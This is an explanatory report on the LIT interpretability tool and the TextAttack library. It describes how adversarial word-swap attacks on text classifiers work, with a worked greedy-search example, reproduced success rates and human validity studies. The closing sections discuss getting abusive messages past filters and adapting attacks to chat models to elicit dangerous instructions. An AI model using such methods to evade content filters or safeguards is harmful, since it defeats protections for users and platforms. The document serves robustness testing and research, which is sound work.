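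Sequence Salience offers gradient length and gradient times embedding because both are quick to compute. Bastings and colleagues recommended gradient length for BERT, but they tested it on classifiers, so the recommendation may not hold for models that write whole paragraphs. Gradient times embedding averaged only 0.44 on BERT in the same tests.

### Releases and users up to 2026

Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), which maintains LIT, extended it beyond text in 2021, when version 0.4 added preliminary support for images and tables. In December 2022 the group renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool, keeping the abbreviation. The version that introduced the new name could handle up to 100,000 examples, according to PAIR's *Releases*. Version 1.1 added Sequence Salience, which soon supported GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. Version 1.3, which SourceForge (2024) dates to October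 of that year, made LIT easier to run on Google Cloud and added Gemini to the models available for prompt debugging.

LIT's latest release, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), is a small update from 20 December 2024. In November 2026 PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still offered that version and described the project as "under active development", but Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PAIR-code/lit committers* counted no substantive changes to the code in the year to December 2026. PAIR's code listing on GitHub gives 20 February 2026 as LIT's last update, but three of the group's other projects have the same date, so this was probably routine maintenance. PAIR has formally closed some of its other tools, but not LIT. The project always depended on a few people, with Ryan Mullins, Ian Tenney and James Wexler making about 58% of all recorded changes.

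The best-documented direct use comes from inside Google. Jasmijn Bastings, who also co-wrote the LIT paper, and colleagues at Google used LIT for their comparison of saliency maps and for a public demo of their models. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends the software to developers who use Gemma and suggests that they involve colleagues from policy and legal teams. Google evidently thought LIT good enough to promote, but the recommendation doesn't show how many developers followed it.

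There is little evidence from outside the company. Ecosyste.ms' *lit-nlp* lists two packages and six code repositories that depend on LIT, and 6,641 downloads in one month in late 2026. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so the number of people downloading it is probably much smaller.

In July 2022 the LIT team used PAIR's *lit-annoucements* mailing list to recruit people for a user study of LIT. *From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023) reported on 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Most of the researchers had worked on LIT, but it is unclear whether their study grew out of the 2022 call. The practitioners did very different work but had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, including how to frame the problem and how to work with other teams. In a follow-up with seven people, the self-described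 experts still needed regular help with the methods. The study was qualitative and covered interpretability methods in general, so it doesn't show whether people find more errors with LIT than without it.

### Tools that change a model's internal values

LIT shows some of what happens inside a model. It can display the embeddings at each layer and the attention weights, which determine how the model combines information from different tokens. Since version 0.4 it has also included TCAV, which looks for a direction in a layer's values that corresponds to a human concept and measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes in that direction. In all the cases above, however, the user changes only the text.

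Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the steps by which a network computes its answer, also change values inside the model while it runs. The usual technique is called *activation patching*. Suppose a classifier gives "A slow film, but never a dull one" a 95% probability of being positive, and the version with "lively" 15%. The researcher saves the internal values from the first sentence, runs the second, and overwrites the values at one layer and one token with the saved ones. If the probability rises to 75%, the patch has recovered

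(0.75 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 75%

of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the model carries the relevant information. Swapping "dull" for "lively" in LIT would show that the word matters, but not where in the network the model combines it with "never".

TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda started, lets researchers read and overwrite values at named points inside many open models. NNsight does the same for PyTorch models more generally and can run experiments on a shared remote server when a model is too large for the researcher's machine. Both are mainly for people who write code.

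Neuronpedia, a website for browsing *features*, is closer to LIT in form. Features are patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a recognisable theme, and the site shows the texts in which each one is most active. In 2025 Anthropic released open tools for circuit tracing, which draw a graph of the features that led from a prompt to an output. Users can explore these graphs for Google's Gemma 2 2B on Neuronpedia, as Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* describes. The tools replace parts of the model with a more readable approximation, so a graph is a hypothesis about the real model. Users can test it by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

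These tools are better suited than LIT to questions about mechanism because they let people intervene, but the answers may not be useful. *Interpretability The Missing Link in Enterprise AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sensibly argues that a method is not yet an operational tool if it can't detect, steer or diagnose behaviour better than simple baselines. For many everyday faults, editing the prompt and running it again is a strong baseline. LIT is also more convenient for finding which groups of examples a model gets wrong.

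The newer browser tools share several interface ideas with LIT. They shade tokens by strength, link views, and let the user change something and see the result at once. It is unclear whether their makers took these ideas from LIT, since the ideas are older. Tenney and colleagues likened their point cloud to a 2016 tool and loosely followed a 2018 system in the summarisation case.

To compute saliency for a large model, Sequence Salience needs a way to read values between the model's layers. In a 2024 paper, Tenney and colleagues suggest an interface for this, which they say is similar to Garcon, a tool that Anthropic's interpretability researchers described in 2021.

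## How TextAttack builds and compares attacks on text models

TextAttack automates the work of thinking up edits, which LIT users mostly do themselves. It generates altered versions of a text and runs the model on them until the model fails or there is nothing left to try. Six researchers at the University of Virginia and MIT built it, and their main idea was to break attacks into interchangeable parts.

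Morris and colleagues divide every attack into four:

- The *goal function* decides whether the attack has succeeded and scores how close it is. For a classifier, success usually means any wrong label.
- The *transformation* proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym or swapping two letters.
- The *constraints* reject changes that alter the text too much, for example because the new word is a different part of speech.
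- The *search method* decides which changes to try and in what order.

In symbols, the attack starts with a text x that the model F classifies correctly and looks for a text x′ such that

G(F, x′) is true, and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are all true

where G is the goal function and each C is a constraint. The search method matters because nobody can try everything. A 20-word sentence with ten possible replacements per word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

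### Sixteen attacks from shared parts

The 16 published attacks in the 2020 version share many parts. The table shows six of these attacks, all designed to make a model predict a wrong label.

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words with similar embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
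| Genetic attack | Words with similar embeddings | Word similarity, share of words changed, fit with nearby words | Genetic algorithm |
| BAE | Words that BERT predicts for the gap | Sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| PWWS | Synonyms from a thesaurus | None specific to this attack | Greedy, most important words first |
| TextBugger | Character edits | Sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
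| DeepWordBug | Character edits | Number of characters changed | Greedy, most important words first |

Ordinary embeddings often place "good" close to "bad", so TextFooler and the genetic attack use embeddings that other researchers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered sentences, combines the most promising ones and changes them further.

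Eight of the 16 attacks use the greedy search, and six use the adjusted embeddings. TextBugger and DeepWordBug differ mainly in how they limit their edits. Input reduction also fits the scheme, and its goal is to keep the label while deleting words. Someone who wants to use TextFooler on a translation system only has to write a new goal function.

Only one of the 16 attacks, HotFlip, needs the model's gradients. For the others, the user supplies a function that takes text and returns the model's output, which is much less work than connecting a model to LIT's saliency tools.

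### A greedy search on one sentence

Suppose a classifier gives "a perfect little film" a 96% probability of being positive. The search first ranks the words by deleting each in turn and measuring how far this probability falls. It skips "a" because none of the attacks change very common words.

| Deleted word | Remaining text | Confidence in "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | a little film | 58% | 38 points |
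| film | a perfect little | 91% | 5 points |
| little | a perfect film | 94% | 2 points |

The search starts with "perfect" because that word matters most. The transformation generates four candidate replacements, and a constraint requires a similarity of at least 0.5 between the embeddings of the old and new words.

| Replacement | Similarity to "perfect" | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
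| ideal | 0.92 | 93% |
| flawless | 0.86 | 90% |
| spotless | 0.71 | 38% |
| finished | 0.42 | Rejected before the model runs |

"Spotless" brings the confidence below 50%, so the label flips to "negative" and the search stops after seven runs of the model: one on the original, three to rank the words and three on replacements.

If the similarity threshold is raised to 0.9, only "ideal" passes, and the search keeps it because it lowers the confidence slightly. The search then replaces "film" with "movie", which lowers the confidence to 91%, and "little" with "small", which lowers it to 89%. No words remain to replace, so the attack fails. Its final text, "a ideal small movie", also has a grammatical error because the attack has no grammar constraint.

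The classifier is the same in both runs and still mishandles "spotless". A success rate therefore depends on the constraints as well as the model, and a failed attack doesn't show that the model is robust. Morris and colleagues illustrate TextAttack with this swap and consider the meaning unchanged, but whether it should count is debatable, since few people would call a film spotless.

### Reproducing and comparing published attacks

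Morris and colleagues checked their versions by running five of the attacks and comparing the success rates with those in the original papers. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Model and task | Originally reported | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT, short film reviews | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT, long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT, news topics | 86.7% | 79.5% |
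| PSO (a population-based search) | BERT, whether one sentence follows from another | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| BAE | BERT, short film reviews | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack | LSTM, long film reviews (IMDB) | 97.0% | 73.0% |

The largest gap is for the genetic attack, where TextAttack's figure comes from a later, faster variant. That variant checks more strictly whether a new word fits its context, so a lower success rate was to be expected. PSO had more synonyms to choose from than in the original. For BAE, the paper explains a difference between the LSTM models but not the 13-point gap on BERT. The IMDB results also likely contain some noise, because the test used only 100 reviews after certain attacks took more than four days to process 1,000.

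These results show that the attacks broadly work as published, but also how much small choices matter. TextFooler's creators reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's, but this may not mean their search method was better, because TextFooler also accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, whereas the genetic attack required at least 0.75.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, used TextAttack to test whether TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its search method or its looser constraints. They ran TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search on BERT with the same constraints. Under TextFooler's loose constraints, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and the greedy search 91.1%. Under much stricter constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.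 TextFooler's apparent advantage therefore came from its looser constraints. Its greedy search is still the better choice for most users because, under the loose constraints, it ran the model an average of 77 times per text, compared with 3,226 for the genetic search.

This is probably the best demonstration of the four-part design. It also qualifies the original promise that users could benchmark any attack with a single command. Morris and colleagues now advise against directly comparing the ready-made attacks, because each has its own thresholds.

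### Training on altered texts

TextAttack can also use its attacks to improve a model. In *adversarial training*, it first trains the model normally, then replaces the training texts with adversarial versions that keep the original labels. It periodically generates new versions aimed at the model's current weaknesses. The table shows how accurately an LSTM sentiment classifier labelled film-review sentences after different kinds of training.

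| Training | No attack | Under TextFooler | Under DeepWordBug | Under HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.30% | 2.23% | 23.46% | 64.57% |
| Against DeepWordBug, 75 passes through the data | 73.16% | 13.42% | 44.74% | 66.87% |
| Against TextFooler, 20 passes | 61.85% | 29.63% | 40.09% | 55.75% |

Training against TextFooler cut that attack's success rate from 97% to 52%, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell to 62%, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. This general decline also explains the model's lower accuracy under HotFlip, because HotFlip succeeded on a smaller share of the sentences the model had originally classified correctly. Training against DeepWordBug looks like a better tradeoff, since it nearly doubled accuracy under that attack and lowered ordinary accuracy by only four points.

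In a later, less encouraging experiment, Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a set of 9,595 film-review sentences and fine-tuned BERT on the combined set. Accuracy fell slightly and robustness didn't change significantly. They had generated the examples only once, so the model was never trained on attacks against its new weaknesses, which may be why the results differ from the earlier ones.

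*Data augmentation* is simpler because the software adds altered copies of the training texts without checking whether they fool the model. In the original paper, this helped a small neural network most when it had very few training examples. The copies can be poor. In TextAttack's documentation, one method turns "What I cannot create, I do not understand" into "What I notable create, I do not understand".

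### Whether the meaning survives

If an attack changes a text's meaning, the altered text can make a model look worse than it is, and training on it with the old label teaches the model a mistake. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement that TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They considered an average of 4 the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

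In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from "positive" to "negative", which is hard to call an error because the meaning had changed too. A grammar checker also found new mistakes in half of TextFooler's texts.

They then tightened the constraints until people generally agreed that the attacks preserved the text's meaning. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and had the grammar checker reject any text with a new error. TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, and from 85–95% to below 15% on the four other datasets. The word similarity constraint mattered most. Without it, success on the short reviews rose to 52.9%.

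The low figures probably understate how often a valid attack exists, because a strict automatic filter also rejects good sentences. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) show why such filters work poorly in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. A widely used sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, while the version with "tasty" scored 0.89. Any threshold that accepts "tasty" would therefore also accept "bad". The encoder has trouble with opposites because it learned mainly from the contexts in which words appear.

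Herel and colleagues had five people judge TextFooler's altered sentences instead of relying on a threshold. On short film reviews, the success rate fell from 96.4% to 41.5% after they removed texts that had lost their original meaning. That is far above 10.6%, but the studies attacked different models, and Herel and colleagues required less similarity. On Yelp reviews, the rate fell from 90.5% to 7.2%, so the result depends heavily on the kind of text.

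### What larger human studies found

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) used TextAttack to run nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers and showed a selection of the results to 378 people. Participants saw original and altered texts in random order, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

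| Text | Given the original label | Thought to be altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that people disagreed with the original label for 28% of the altered texts. People also disagreed with it for 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

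TextFooler does much better here than its meaning ratings suggest. A reader can notice that a sentence's meaning has changed and still see that the reviewer liked the film, and for a sentiment classifier only the label has to stay the same. BAE has the opposite problem. It uses BERT to fill the gap with words that fit the sentence, so the text looks fairly natural, but a word that fits may well be an antonym of the original.

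The study covered only sentiment in English texts of up to 50 words. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) covered more tasks in *Adversarial GLUE*, using 14 attack methods to build AdvGLUE, a harder version of five GLUE tasks. They kept an automatically generated example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. TextFooler's success rate on sentiment was 95.38% before filtering and 8.97% after.

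The paper's summary overstates how many examples people rejected. It attributes the loss of about 90% of examples to changed meanings or confused annotators, but automatic filters had removed 60–80% of them before any annotator saw them, for changing too many words or failing to fool two other models. The annotators then rejected roughly half to two thirds of the rest, which is still a high share.

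The models also did badly on the examples that passed. ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT, averaged 93.16 on ordinary GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. So invalid examples make these models look weaker than they are, but don't account for all of the weakness. But the filters favoured difficult examples, so the AdvGLUE score doesn't estimate how often ELECTRA would fail in normal use.

### Attackers who don't need natural text

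All this criticism assumes that an attack should produce text that people find natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, disagree where security is concerned. Someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter can use odd spacing or spelling as long as readers still understand the message.

They also argue that much of the research assumes attackers have unrealistic advantages. A real filter usually shows only whether it let a message through, not its confidence, and may not allow hundreds of attempts. The greedy search above couldn't rank the words in "a perfect little film" from labels alone, because deleting any one of them leaves the label at "positive".

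This is a good objection to requiring naturalness in every attack, but an attack still has to preserve the meaning of the text, and many of TextAttack's word replacements don't. Naturalness also matters for some attackers. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read fluently. A developer who uses TextAttack to test a spam filter should therefore decide what a spammer would need before choosing the constraints.

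### Use and maintenance

Dyrmishi and colleagues, who worked outside the TextAttack project, took both the attacks and the target models for their study from TextAttack, so its default settings affected what their participants read. They left out HotFlip because it didn't work with recent BERT-based models.

Other mentions are weaker evidence. *Adversarial GLUE* discusses TextAttack as an earlier toolkit, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) credits the library with implementing many popular attacks, but neither remark shows that the researchers ran its code. Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026), a commercial product for testing classifiers, offers PWWS, BAE and TextBugger. This doesn't show that it uses TextAttack, because all three attacks are older than TextAttack's paper or independent of it. The product does show that companies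 still saw a use for these attacks in July 2026, though under the label of "traditional" machine learning.

Ecosyste.ms recorded no code changes to TextAttack between July 2024 and April 2025, when the project had 72 open issues. Version 0.3.11 came out in August 2026. The documentation lists 21 attacks, and Morris and colleagues still describe the software as "alpha".

### From fixed labels to chat models

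The transformations and most of the constraints work only on text, so they can alter a question to a chatbot as easily as a film review. The search methods also work on chatbots if something scores each attempt, but 3,226 runs per text could be expensive when a company charges for each one. HotFlip needs gradients, so it can't be used on a model that runs only on a company's servers.

The goal function is much harder to transfer. Thirteen of the original 16 attacks succeed when a classifier's label changes, and a chat model has no fixed label. TextAttack has two goals for models that write text. One requires an output that shares no words with the original output, and the other minimises a standard measure of word overlap. Both suit attacks on translation better than tests of a chatbot. If a chatbot answers "Yes, definitely" to one version of a question and "It certainly is" to another, the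 answers share no words but agree. Conversely, adding "not" to a long answer can make it wrong while barely changing the overlap. Many chat models also vary their wording from one run to the next, so the edit may not be what changed the answer.

One solution is to tell the chat model to reply only "positive" or "negative", so that it acts as a classifier. The usual goal then applies, but the attack tests only a small part of what the model does. For open-ended answers, a person or another model has to judge whether each answer is wrong, so the judge's mistakes also affect the attack's success rate.

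TextAttack's release notes for version 0.3.10 list prompt augmentation, which makes several altered versions of a prompt and collects a language model's response to each. In the documentation's example, a small Google model still classifies "This movie is great!" as positive after "film" replaces "movie" or "fabulous" replaces "great". The feature leaves the user to search for failures and decide whether a response is wrong.

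The right constraints depend on the purpose of the test. Testing whether a chatbot gives consistent advice when people reword a question requires altered questions that keep the same meaning, and the human studies above are a strong reason to check a sample by hand. A test of whether a chatbot can be tricked into giving dangerous instructions can drop the requirement for natural text, since a real attacker wouldn't care how odd the prompt looked.
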